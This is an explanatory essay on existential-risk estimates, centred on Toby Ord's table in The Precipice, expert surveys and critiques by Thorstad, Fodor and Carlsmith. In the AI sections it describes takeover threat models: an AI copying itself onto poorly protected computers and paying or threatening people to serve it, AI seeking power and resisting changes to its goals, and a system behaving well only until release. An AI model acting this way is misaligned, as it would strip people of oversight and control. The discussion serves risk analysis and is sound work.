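Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and the respondents' answers about particular tasks support this warning. Between 2016 and the later surveys, the forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks moved later. Then, in the year to 2023, the forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier. Such a shift after one eventful year suggests that respondents sometimes err in the same direction, and pooling their guesses doesn't correct errors they share.

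In 2023 respondents gave at least an even chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and a 10% chance that it would beat people at every task by 2027. The software forecast now looks cautious. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported major gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September. No system yet does every task better and more cheaply than people, so the 2047 forecast could still prove right, but it reflects what researchers believed in 2023. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

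AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but a year later Grace still listed the results as coming soon. More recent studies used different questions, so their results can't be added to the table. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those at universities were more doubtful than those at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth. Grace's respondents are people who publish at conferences, and their answers may likewise differ from those of staff who see unreleased models.

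*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts, a method that FHI's 2008 workshop had recommended. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

Opinion about the pace of development may have shifted more clearly. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so part of the rise may come from the wording.

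The 2023 answers are still the usual comparison for estimates of extinction risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment that put Grace's question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their 10% is double the median answer of the 1,321 researchers, and the more expensive models tended to give higher figures. But language models learn from human writing, which includes years of argument about these surveys, so their answers are hardly an independent check on the surveys' results.

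## Toby Ord's table of risks and the total of one in six

Ord wanted to compare all the dangers on one scale, whereas the surveys of AI researchers had covered only one danger. He published a table of estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), a book for general readers that he wrote while at FHI. Each figure is the probability he personally gives to a danger causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The last column, calculated from his figures, shows how much each row contributes to their sum.

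| Danger | Chance in the next 100 years | As a percentage | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | Under 0.1% |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | Under 0.1% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | Under 0.1% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
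| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | Under 0.1% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 18% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% | 53% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 18% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% | 11% |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 16.7% | n/a |

Four rows account for 98% of the sum, and two of those are catch-all categories. Ord's "other anthropogenic risks" include permanent dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. The unforeseen row covers dangers nobody has thought of yet. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that someone 50 or 100 years ago would have done badly at naming the coming century's worst dangers, so it would be rash to give unknown dangers only a tiny share of the total. He was less sure how to answer someone who thought his figure of one in 30 for unforeseen risks was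 too low.

### From a hazard to a row

Ord started from a scientific figure for the hazard where one existed, such as the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth. He then judged how likely the event would be to destroy humanity's potential. He told Wiblin and colleagues that readers could rely on the scientific figures in his chapters, and that he had confined his own subjective estimates to the table. He didn't expect a few pages on each danger to compel anyone to accept his estimates. But he thought it almost irresponsible to call a risk serious for a whole book without telling readers whether he meant one in a million or something much higher.

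Asteroids are the risk with the best data. Astronomers know of four near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, and think there are no others. In an average century, the chance of one this large hitting the Earth is about one in 1.5 million. None of the four is on course to hit it in the next hundred years, so Ord put the chance for this century at least 100 times lower, at no more than about one in 150 million.

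Ord's estimate in this row is one in a million, so most of the risk must come from another source. Asteroids between one and ten kilometres across could account for some of it. Astronomers think there are about 920 of these and have found 95% of them. If bodies at least a kilometre across hit once every 500,000 years, as in the estimate Bostrom cited, the chance that one of the undiscovered 5% hits in a century is roughly one in 100,000. Most of these are probably close to one kilometre across, and few impacts of that size would end humanity's potential.

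Comets could account for the rest of the risk. They hit the Earth far less often than asteroids overall, but a larger share of them are very large, and a ten-kilometre comet is about as likely to hit in an average century as an asteroid of that size. A comet also arrives faster and with less warning. Nobody has a way to deflect either at that size, because a ten-kilometre body has about a thousand times the mass of a one-kilometre one. The estimate also depends on whether people could live through years of cold and failed harvests, perhaps on stored food, which astronomers can't determine by observation.

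Ord's estimate for supervolcanoes depends more on judgement. He put the chance of an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at about one in 200 per century and the existential risk at one in 10,000, which implies that about one such eruption in 50 would be an existential catastrophe. He kept the second figure low because humanity has already survived 2,000 centuries of exposure to supervolcanoes. He put the risk from exploding stars at one in a billion, since none of the nearest thousand or so stars seems close to exploding. The main effect of a nearby explosion would be damage to the ozone layer, which people might survive by staying indoors and farming in protective suits.

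For nuclear war, both steps are guesses. Ord gave a 5% chance to a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential:

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

He had expected a higher figure before he did the research. He was most impressed that scientists now working on nuclear winter don't suggest it would cause extinction, even though they might be the most likely to hold extreme views. New Zealand and south-east Australia have long coasts and could rely partly on fishing, and he couldn't see why industrial society should collapse there. The remaining 2% comes mostly from effects that nobody has modelled. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter, and a future arms race could produce many times more weapons than exist today.

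The 2% also depends on whether survivors could rebuild. Ord had in mind a collapse so complete that no civilisation was left anywhere, as was the case 15,000 years ago. Civilisation has since arisen independently more than five times, so he found it hard to believe that it would probably never return. The funder Open Philanthropy has worried more about losing industry, which has arisen only once. According to Ord, some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others at 10%. Someone could therefore accept his 5% and still arrive at a very different figure for the row. Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 table also has 5% for a nuclear war that crosses their threshold, but they then gave infinite impact a one in 1,000 chance, a twentieth of Ord's one in 50.

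Ord gave climate change the same figure as nuclear war, one in 1,000, but his reason was less specific. He knew of no mechanism by which warming could plausibly end humanity's potential, and he found that even 20°C of warming would probably leave substantial habitable areas. The figure mainly reflects the chance that the models have missed something about a change that civilisation has never experienced. His estimate for other environmental damage, which covers overpopulation, scarce resources and the loss of species, is ten times his estimate for natural pandemics, which may surprise readers of a book published in March 2020. The pandemic estimate is lower because humanity has survived natural disease for far longer than it has survived industrial damage to its environment.

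Ord had no hazard figure to start from for engineered pandemics, so he compared them with natural ones. Evolution favours germs that spread, and favours killing the host only when that helps them spread, whereas someone who builds a weapon may be trying to cause as many deaths as possible. He thought little of the risk came from laboratories that make pathogens more dangerous to study them, because the results are only somewhat worse than wild strains. Military programmes have more resources and worse aims. Over the whole century, though, he thought more of the risk came from small groups that want to kill everyone, because biological techniques spread so quickly. He said students could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR about a year after the breakthroughs that produced it. If thousands or millions of times as many people can make a pathogen, it becomes more likely that one of them wants to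 end the world.

That is a reason to put the figure well above one in 10,000, but not to choose one in 30 over one in 300. Ord also told Wiblin and colleagues that he had held back "quite a lot" about the worst possibilities, to avoid giving anyone ideas. He accepted that readers shouldn't simply trust people who say they have heard frightening things.

### What the figures assume

Ord dated an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, the last moment at which people could have prevented it. Suppose an asteroid kills everyone in 2125, and the last chance to store enough food was in 2115. The catastrophe counts as happening in 2115, within the table's hundred years. The rule matters most for climate change, whose worst effects may come long after the emissions. A survey question about whether humanity will be extinct by a certain date would miss such cases.

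Ord's total of one in six also assumes that people will respond to the dangers. He expected near misses and visible progress in AI and biotechnology to alarm them into acting. On the more common assumption of business as usual, his total would have been about one in three. He preferred the lower number because a probability normally means someone's best guess about what will happen, and because business as usual is hard to define. This choice makes his table awkward to compare with others. A reader who shares all his views about the technology but expects governments to do very little would put the total at about one in three, but couldn't adjust the separate rows, because the table doesn't show how much Ord took off each one.

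In the table's caption, Ord adds that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", and that the figures should give the right order of magnitude. Michael Aird, then working with the research group Convergence Analysis, found this surprisingly precise for such a subject and suggested that some figures might be wrong by a factor of ten to 50. The factor of three may come from rounding. Most of the rows are powers of ten, and the halfway point between one power of ten and the next, measured in multiples, is the square root of ten, about 3.2. An estimate within a factor of three of the truth therefore has roughly the right number of zeros. Rounding would explain the choice of three, but it gives no reason to be confident that the estimates have the right order of magnitude.

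Ord's other remarks support Aird's case. He told Wiblin and colleagues that someone who put the risk from AI at 2% would not be very far from his own 10%, because on such an uncertain question it takes little evidence to move a person by a factor of five. He also said that the biggest and most uncertain figures could change the most, which is hard to reconcile with a single margin for every row. The pandemic figures from his own institute differ by much more than a factor of three. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models together gave at most 0.027% per century, and Ord's figure is more than 120 times that, although it also allows for future technology. However, "could easily be" doesn't rule out larger errors, and Ord may have meant only that an error of a factor of three wouldn't surprise him.

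Even a factor of three makes a large difference to the total. If the dangers were independent, dividing every row of Ord's table by three would give a total of about 6%, and multiplying every row by three would give about 47%.

### The dispute over engineered pandemics

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, searched the book's pages on disease for an argument supporting the figure of one in 30 and found none. Ord lists laboratory escapes and concludes that even the most secure laboratories are not safe enough for pathogens that could cause a pandemic on the scale of 1918. Thorstad objects that nobody thinks a repeat of 1918 would end humanity's potential. A thousand-page assessment of such research, commissioned by the US government, modelled a worst case of 80 million deaths.

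Ord cites the Soviet biological weapons programme's 9,000 scientists and its reported stockpile of more than 20 tons of smallpox. Thorstad quotes a weapons expert who judged that the programme never produced anything that would have changed the outcome of a single battle. Ord suggests that states might seek a deterrent by developing a pathogen that threatens everyone, but they already have nuclear weapons, which are much easier to aim.

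The two also disagree about terrorists. Ord's best example of people who wanted to destroy humanity is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 22 people with nerve agents and tried but failed to make an anthrax weapon. Thorstad denies that the cult had this aim, and adds that Ord needs to show that biotechnology will give such a group the means, not that it has the motive. Thorstad cites Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expect any real attack to involve a second-rate strain and crude equipment, and to kill far fewer people than in the scenarios people usually imagine.

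A reader replied in the comments that Ord's figure covers the rest of the century, and that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it is now. This is a good reply to the Soviet example, because the failures of a programme using 1980s biology are weak evidence about what people could do with much better tools. Nobody can have evidence from 2085, but another commenter answered that past trends still help. One could check, for instance, whether laboratory accidents have become more common as DNA sequencing has become cheaper. Vaccines and protective equipment will also improve, so better technology won't necessarily increase the overall risk.

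Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the one in 10,000 figure for natural pandemics, and doubts that anyone would expect an existential catastrophe in 10,000 reruns of Covid-19. The first commenter pointed out that the right comparison is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far deadlier than Covid-19. Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical of figures like Ord's is also weaker than it sounds, because it rests on the views of only a few groups of researchers. There is still no settled expert view. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that smart people can't agree how much to fear attacks planned with AI's help, because none has happened yet.

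Thorstad is right that the book's argument does not justify one in 30. His criticism does much less to show that the true risk is low, and he gives no figure of his own in the post. Ord's figure is left as the opinion of someone who has studied the subject for years and says he cannot safely publish all of his reasons.

### Adding up the rows

Ord's eleven figures add up to about 19%. If the dangers are independent, one has to multiply the chances of surviving each, as with the 2008 survey. Asteroids and exploding stars are too unlikely to matter here:

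1 − (0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999²) ≈ 17.8%

The risks in Ord's table combine to 17.8%, or about one in 5.6, which rounds to his one in six. Without AI, the same calculation gives 8.7%, or about one in 11. Pandemics matter less, since replacing Ord's one in 30 for engineered pandemics with the 0.027% from the 2017 models lowers the total only to 15.0%. *The Precipice* describes the present century as uniquely dangerous, and *Critical review of The Precipice* attributes about ten of Ord's 17 percentage points of risk to AI and another three to engineered pandemics. Someone who accepts Thorstad's criticism in full can therefore still end up close to Ord's total, unless they also think AI is safe.

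The dangers are probably not independent. If governments cooperate badly, they will probably handle both AI and biotechnology badly, so several dangers would tend to occur in the same futures. This overlap lowers the total, because a future ruined by two dangers counts only once. The total would be 10% if the other dangers were fatal only in futures that AI would have ruined anyway, and 19% if no future contained more than one fatal danger.

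Overlap between the dangers also affects how much removing one of them lowers the total risk. If the dangers are independent, making AI perfectly safe lowers the total by 9.1 percentage points rather than ten, because other dangers would still destroy a few of the futures this saves. If they overlap completely, preventing every engineered pandemic does not lower the total until AI is safe as well. *A critique of The Precipice* disputes a good deal in the chapter that contains the table, but praises Ord's mathematics of combined risks as very solid.

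### Risk factors

Some conditions make an existential catastrophe more likely even if they could not cause one by themselves. Ord called them risk factors. To measure one, he asked how much lower the total risk would be if that condition disappeared and everything else stayed the same. His main example is war between great powers, including the threat of it. He guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk would disappear in a century that was certain to have no such war:

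1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60

This is about 1.7 percentage points, or roughly 17 times the table's figure for nuclear war. It is so much larger because countries that don't fear one another would build fewer weapons of every kind and find it easier to cooperate on other dangers. The table's rows already include the 1.7 points, so adding them to the total would count them twice. The effects of different risk factors can't simply be added together either, because if peace between the great powers had already removed much of the danger, other improvements would have less left to remove.

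Ord thought climate change might matter somewhat more as a risk factor than as a direct cause of catastrophe, and guessed that it adds between 0.1 and one percentage point. He doubted the common scenario of two separate disasters, such as extreme warming and then a pandemic, because two unrelated events that each have a 1% chance will both happen only once in 10,000 times. He found it more plausible that even moderate warming would strain governments and international relations enough to increase the biggest risks by about a tenth. For AI and engineered pandemics together, that would be about 1.2 points, slightly above the top of his range, so these are very loose guesses. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk considered climate change a much bigger existential risk than he did, largely because of such indirect effects.

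He also told Wiblin and colleagues that the idea was dangerous because people can present almost any good cause, such as better education, as an indirect way to reduce existential risk. They might then carry on with what they already wanted to do, while the specific dangers stayed neglected.

### What Ord used the numbers for

Ord used the table to decide how the world should divide its efforts. He argued that if nobody knows which dangers are easier to reduce, each should get resources in proportion to its share of the total risk. Under that rule, AI would get more than half of the money and asteroids almost none. *A critique of The Precipice* traces the rule to an article by Owen Cotton-Barratt that states it as a conjecture. The critique also questions whether people know so little about which dangers are easier to reduce, since scientists understand disease fairly well and much of the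 remaining work is engineering and regulation, whereas nobody has a precise account of how AI might go wrong.

The total has a second use. If the risk stays at one in six per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is

(5/6)^10 ≈ 0.16

If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have less than an even chance of lasting four centuries. Ord concluded that the present period, which he called the Precipice, can last only a handful of centuries before people either reduce the risk or fail to survive it. The arithmetic gives no reason to expect that they will reduce it. Ord's conclusion depends heavily on the figure. At 1% per century, humanity would have a 90% chance of lasting ten centuries, and the Precipice could last a very long time.

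It seems natural to add that the higher the risk, the more valuable it is to reduce it. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, a paper for the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, argues almost the reverse, and it starts from a simple model of Ord's. Suppose every century of human life has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of ending everything. The expected value of the future is then

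v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of one in six, the future is worth five centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

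fr × v/r = fv

The risk r has dropped out, so halving a large risk is worth exactly as much as halving a small one. This is because a more dangerous world has less future to save. Ord made the same point to Wiblin and colleagues, mainly against people who ignore existential risk because they think it is small. Thorstad directs it at people who think the risk is large and that reducing it is therefore astronomically valuable. In this model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one more century. That is still an enormous benefit, but it is no longer far greater than that of every other good cause.

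The result changes completely if the danger soon passes. Suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls to a much lower level for good. Let V be the value of the future from that point on. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V

The first part is always smaller than v. The second part, which can be huge, is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of being safe. Thorstad's examples set r at 20%. The table instead uses Ord's one in six and shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like this one.

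| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 13.9 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 139 | 80 | 32 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would be wiser to enjoy the time left.

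Ord thinks the danger will be short, and if he is right, the formula does not undermine his view. Thorstad doubts that Ord has good grounds for thinking so. New technology made the present dangerous, and there will be more of it. Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united and more patient. Thorstad replies that even if the largest countries merged into a single world state, its government would have at most about 20 times as many citizens to protect as their governments do now, and so at most 20 times the reason to reduce existential risk. That is far short of the change required. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, societies spend more on safety as they get richer, until the risk falls towards zero. But the danger in that model comes from consumption, whereas Ord mostly fears new technology.

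The paper sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. This is a large omission in a reply to Ord, who thinks AI is more likely than not to go well if it arrives. Even so, the case for enormous sacrifices today requires estimates of how soon and how far the risk will fall, as well as the figure of one in six. Ord's table doesn't include those estimates. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* has since extended the model to more realistic patterns of risk and to efforts whose effects last for different lengths of time.

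### Ord's verdict in 2024

After the book came out, people most often asked Ord how the risks had changed. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, he answered that question for four of the risks.

Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen. The most alarming forecasts had assumed the highest of four standard emissions paths, and the world was now heading for somewhere between the lowest two. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. When he wrote the book, the likely range was 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with about a one in six chance of more. It was now 2.5°C to 4°C, with a 95% chance of being below 5°C. Both changes lowered the existential risk, because much of it had come from the chance of extreme warming.

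Nuclear risk had gone up. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war than anyone expected when Ord was writing. The last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the money for work on arms control, had ended its funding. Ord had kept his estimate low partly because nobody could show how the existing arsenals would cause extinction, and he now thought they would probably grow.

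Ord saw both progress and setbacks on pandemics. Several teams had produced Covid-19 vaccines within a year, when experts had expected at least a couple of years. New ways to detect unknown pathogens and clean indoor air looked promising. But Britain and the United States had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and language models might make it easier to learn how to build a biological weapon. Research that makes pathogens more dangerous was continuing much as before. Ord listed this research among the sources of extreme pandemics that had worried him most in the book, although he had told Wiblin and colleagues in 2020 that it accounted for little of the risk.

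Ord's view of AI was also mixed. Governments were taking the danger more seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing one another, and the shift from game-playing systems to language models had both good and bad effects.

Ord gave no new numbers. He explained that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had changed that much. His two clear verdicts, that the risk from nuclear war had risen and the risk from climate change had fallen, would hardly affect the total. Even if the nuclear risk had tripled and the climate risk had vanished, the sum of the rows would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. He could see no clear direction for AI and engineered pandemics, which account for most of the one in six.

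## Why Ord gave AI one in ten

More than half of Ord's total comes from AI, so anyone who accepts his one in six is largely accepting his one in ten for unaligned AI. In March 2020 he told Wiblin and colleagues how that figure breaks down. He saw about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity in the next hundred years. If they did, he gave humanity an 80% chance of coming through still in charge of its future, which leaves a 20% chance of losing control:

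0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

### Where the 50% and the 20% came from

Ord based the 50% on surveys and his own knowledge of the field. He said typical AI experts gave about even odds of smarter-than-human AI within the century, and that polls of the public had found the same. His first degree was in computer science, and he had been involved with AI for a long time. He thought anyone with a wildly different number would have to justify it.

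The expert surveys were less clear than that suggests. In 2016, Grace's respondents gave two dates for a 50% chance. The date for tasks fell well within Ord's hundred years, but the date for occupations fell outside them, in the 2130s. An even chance by 2120 is a reasonable compromise between the two.

Ord had two reasons for the 20%. People, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, control the future of life on Earth because they are more intelligent and better at communicating, learning from one another and working in teams. A machine that surpassed people at these things would remove that advantage. His second reason was that the researchers trying to give AI human values were finding it extremely difficult and weren't very hopeful, so he found it hard to believe that the chance of success was above 80%.

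These are good reasons to take the danger seriously, but they don't favour 20% over 5% or 50%. Ord more or less accepted this. He said a reasonable starting figure for the chance that people lose control could be anywhere between 5% and 95%, and he saw no reason to start near zero and demand proof. If the AI has a 50% chance of arriving, that range gives a risk of 2.5% to 47.5%.

He also relied on AI researchers to estimate when such machines would arrive, but not how dangerous they would be. The median respondent to a 2016 survey gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if machines could do everything better than people. Multiplying that by Ord's 50% gives 2.5%, a quarter of his 10%. He could reply that most AI researchers don't work on alignment, and those who do are more worried. But people who already fear the problem are more likely to choose to work on it, which makes their pessimism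 weaker evidence.

Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, raised a different doubt. Nobody wants to lose control of the future, so it would be surprising if people took a 20% chance of doing so. Ord agreed that everyone would probably hold back if disaster were certain. But he expected the evidence to stay unclear, so developers would disagree about the danger and the least worried would go ahead. Suppose ten developers each refuse to build a system if they think the chance of disaster is above 5%. If nine put it at 20% or more and one puts it at 2%, that one will build it.

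Ord also described one possible way a machine without a body might take power. Hitler and Stalin each started with the power of one person and came to control a large part of the world's military strength, mostly by influencing other people. An AI could copy itself onto millions of poorly protected computers, then pay, threaten or tempt people into doing physical work for it. He imagined something like a vast criminal underworld that grew as powerful as a nation state.

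### What "unaligned AI" covers

Ord's one in ten is the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, which for him includes outcomes where people survive but have no say over their future. Readers often take it as a chance of extinction, but Ord told the interviewers, "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk." He thought an AI that went badly wrong might well keep people alive, because they would be among the most interesting things it could find. The closest comparison in Grace's surveys is therefore the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, for which the median answer in 2023 was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

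Michael Aird, who had questioned the precision of Ord's table, also noticed that Ord never says exactly which AI disasters the figure includes. The book concentrates on a system that seizes power to pursue its own goals, but Aird listed several other possibilities. A system could try to do what its operators want and make a catastrophic mistake, or it could obey operators who want to dominate everyone else. It could pursue what people believe they value, even though they would want something different on reflection. Systems that pursue no goals could still do harm indirectly, for example by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers.

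Ord's book mentions deliberate misuse and people gradually handing over more decisions to machines. He calls these "other threats", so it is unclear whether his one in ten includes them. If it doesn't, either he thought them negligible or his true estimate for AI is above 10%. Aird pointed out that "negligible" would have to mean very small, since Ord's table includes a danger with odds of one in a billion.

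The way Ord split the figure in the interview suggests that he meant it fairly broadly. His 20% is the chance that humanity stops being in charge of its future, and a slow handover could cause that just as a sudden takeover could. A dictator with obedient machines is harder to classify, because at least one human would still be in charge. That case may belong with the permanent dystopias that Ord counts under other anthropogenic risks.

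An estimate of AI risk can change with the dangers it counts, even if nobody changes their mind. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an online discussion of a later report on the same danger, one commenter warned that a narrow definition of misaligned AI lowers the figure and may falsely reassure readers. If someone puts the risk of an AI takeover at 6%, of misuse at 3% and of indirect harm at 1%, with no overlap, they could honestly report the risk from AI as 6% by counting only takeover, or as 10% by counting all three.

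### Fodor's four steps

James Fodor, who criticised Ord's book soon after it came out, thought several separate claims were implicit in the 20%. He gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones had come true.

| Step | Fodor's probability |
|---|---|
| Within a century, AI outperforms people at essentially everything | 50% |
| It gains enough power to take over | 10% |
| It has a reason to take over | 10% |
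| It wipes people out or stays in control permanently | 10% |
| All four | 0.05% |

Fodor's total is 200 times lower than Ord's, though both start from 50%. If Ord had split his 20% equally among the other three steps, each would have had a probability of about 58%. A difference of less than a factor of six at each of the three steps accounts for the whole gap. Fodor warned that readers shouldn't take his exact numbers very seriously, but he thought listing the steps at least let others see where they disagreed.

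Fodor argued that intelligence matters less for gaining power than Ord supposed. People are probably no cleverer than they were 10,000 years ago, yet they have become far more powerful by cooperating in larger groups and building on what earlier generations learned. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, who were not the greatest minds of their time, took over existing organisations largely through political skill and the loyalty or fear they inspired. Fodor thought a machine without a body would struggle to do the same, and that its human helpers might turn against it.

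Ord had included communication and teamwork among humanity's advantages, so the dispute is partly about the word "intelligence". One reader replied that an AI could deal with people through a screen, as nearly everyone was doing during the pandemic. The reader added that future machines might be better than people at whatever ability brings power. Fodor's point about cooperation could even count against him, because many copies of one system might share information and coordinate better than any human group.

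Fodor's objection about motive is better. Ord's argument fits a system that tries to get as much reward as possible, which would have reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from changing its goals. Fodor argued that people often settle for what is good enough or follow habits, and that machines might do the same. He also thought that researchers might first reach human-level AI by simulating a human brain, and could perhaps bring up that AI to share human values. Ord accepted part of this. He told the interviewers that he would be much less worried about a system that only answered questions, provided nobody could or would turn it into an agent, a system that acts to achieve goals.

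The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to make a similar objection, that an AI would need to have desires before it could want to kill anyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he describes his earlier arguments as the kind that come to mind first and have well-known answers. He is now unsure how worried to be.

Fodor's case is weakest on permanence. He suggested that an AI's values might change over time, so a bad start need not mean a permanently bad future. But by this step the AI has already overcome all human resistance, and its reason for doing so would presumably also be a reason to stay in power. Raising his probability for this step from 10% to 90% increases his total to 0.45%, still far below Ord's 10%.

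### Carlsmith's longer chain

In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk that AI systems would seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered systems that can make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

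| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power, which is an existential catastrophe | about 38% |
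| All of these | about 5% |

The 38% combines his probabilities for the last two premises. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, other writers' summary of the report, notes that he raised the total to more than 10% a year later.

Carlsmith's reasons are more specific than the ones Ord gave in the interview. He gave only a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones, partly because developers could select strongly against visible power-seeking during training. They would also risk lawsuits, regulation and public anger if they released something dangerous. A system might behave well only until its release, but he considered this a fairly specific kind of deception that developers would be looking for.

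He also expected smaller accidents to provoke a response before the worst could happen. Governments might ban certain systems, just as some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents. Such a response could fail if AI improved so fast that nobody had time to learn from the accidents, or if safe systems performed worse and cautious companies lost out to reckless ones. He mentioned climate change as a danger that governments have understood for decades without solving.

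Carlsmith's original total of 5% implies about an 8% chance of catastrophe once such systems are possible, well under half of Ord's 20%. If he left the 65% unchanged when he revised his total, that chance rose to more than 15%. His estimate also stops at 2070, about 50 years before Ord's, and would presumably be higher over the longer period. By 2022, he and Ord were close to agreement. This somewhat supports Ord's figure, but not independently, since Carlsmith drew on Ord's work. Carlsmith also admitted that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it, and that he found it hard to correct for this.

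### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Carlsmith saw several ways a long chain of steps could mislead. People tend to avoid very high probabilities, so every extra step lowers the answer. Someone who cautiously puts 80% on each step will reach 64% with two steps and 26% with six. People may also judge a later step without properly imagining that the earlier ones have happened. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, attempts to control them have evidently gone badly, and that should raise the probability of worse to come. Finally, a catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps didn't. A company might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

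Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, also argued in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith could have asked how humanity might reach lasting safety instead of how it might fail to avoid a catastrophe. Nate Soares, another critic, similarly thought it more natural to look for the many separate ways things could go wrong. If safety requires four things and each has an 80% chance, given the others, the chance of getting all four is only 41%. Giving each step a cautious 80% would make disaster look just as unlikely if disaster were the outcome that required all four.

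Short chains have the opposite fault, because they can hide how much has to happen. The outcome Ord put at 20% requires that a machine has the motive and ability to take over, that people fail to stop it, and that they never regain control. A reader who sees only one step may not think about all of these. Carlsmith tried to guard against both problems by restating his argument with fewer premises and as an argument for a good outcome, then making the probabilities in all the versions consistent.

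Two estimates by one of Fodor's readers show why such checks are useful. The reader first followed Fodor's steps, giving 80% to advanced AI arriving, 5% to a single system gaining enough power to take over, 30% to that system having a reason to do so, and 99% to its control being permanent. This came to about 1%. The reader then gave a 10% chance to many AI systems taking over together once they existed, and got about 8%. The estimates differed mainly because the reader thought a takeover by many systems was much more likely than the single-system takeover on Fodor's list, and had little to do with the number of steps.

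### Is 2% much different from 10%?

Ord thought 2% was not far from his own 10%, partly because a little evidence could close the gap. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that much the same actions would make sense at either figure.

The point about evidence is about right, since moving from a probability of 2% to 10% takes a fairly modest amount of evidence. Those probabilities are odds of 1 to 49 and 1 to 9, so the evidence must be about 5.4 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

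However, with a 50% chance of arrival, a total risk of 2% means being 96% sure that humanity would keep control. Wiblin suggested that 95% confidence was a strong claim about a machine that nobody had built or understood. Ord agreed, although he didn't call it unreasonable. The 2% figure is also outside the range of about 3% to 30% given by the factor of three that he allowed for in his table.

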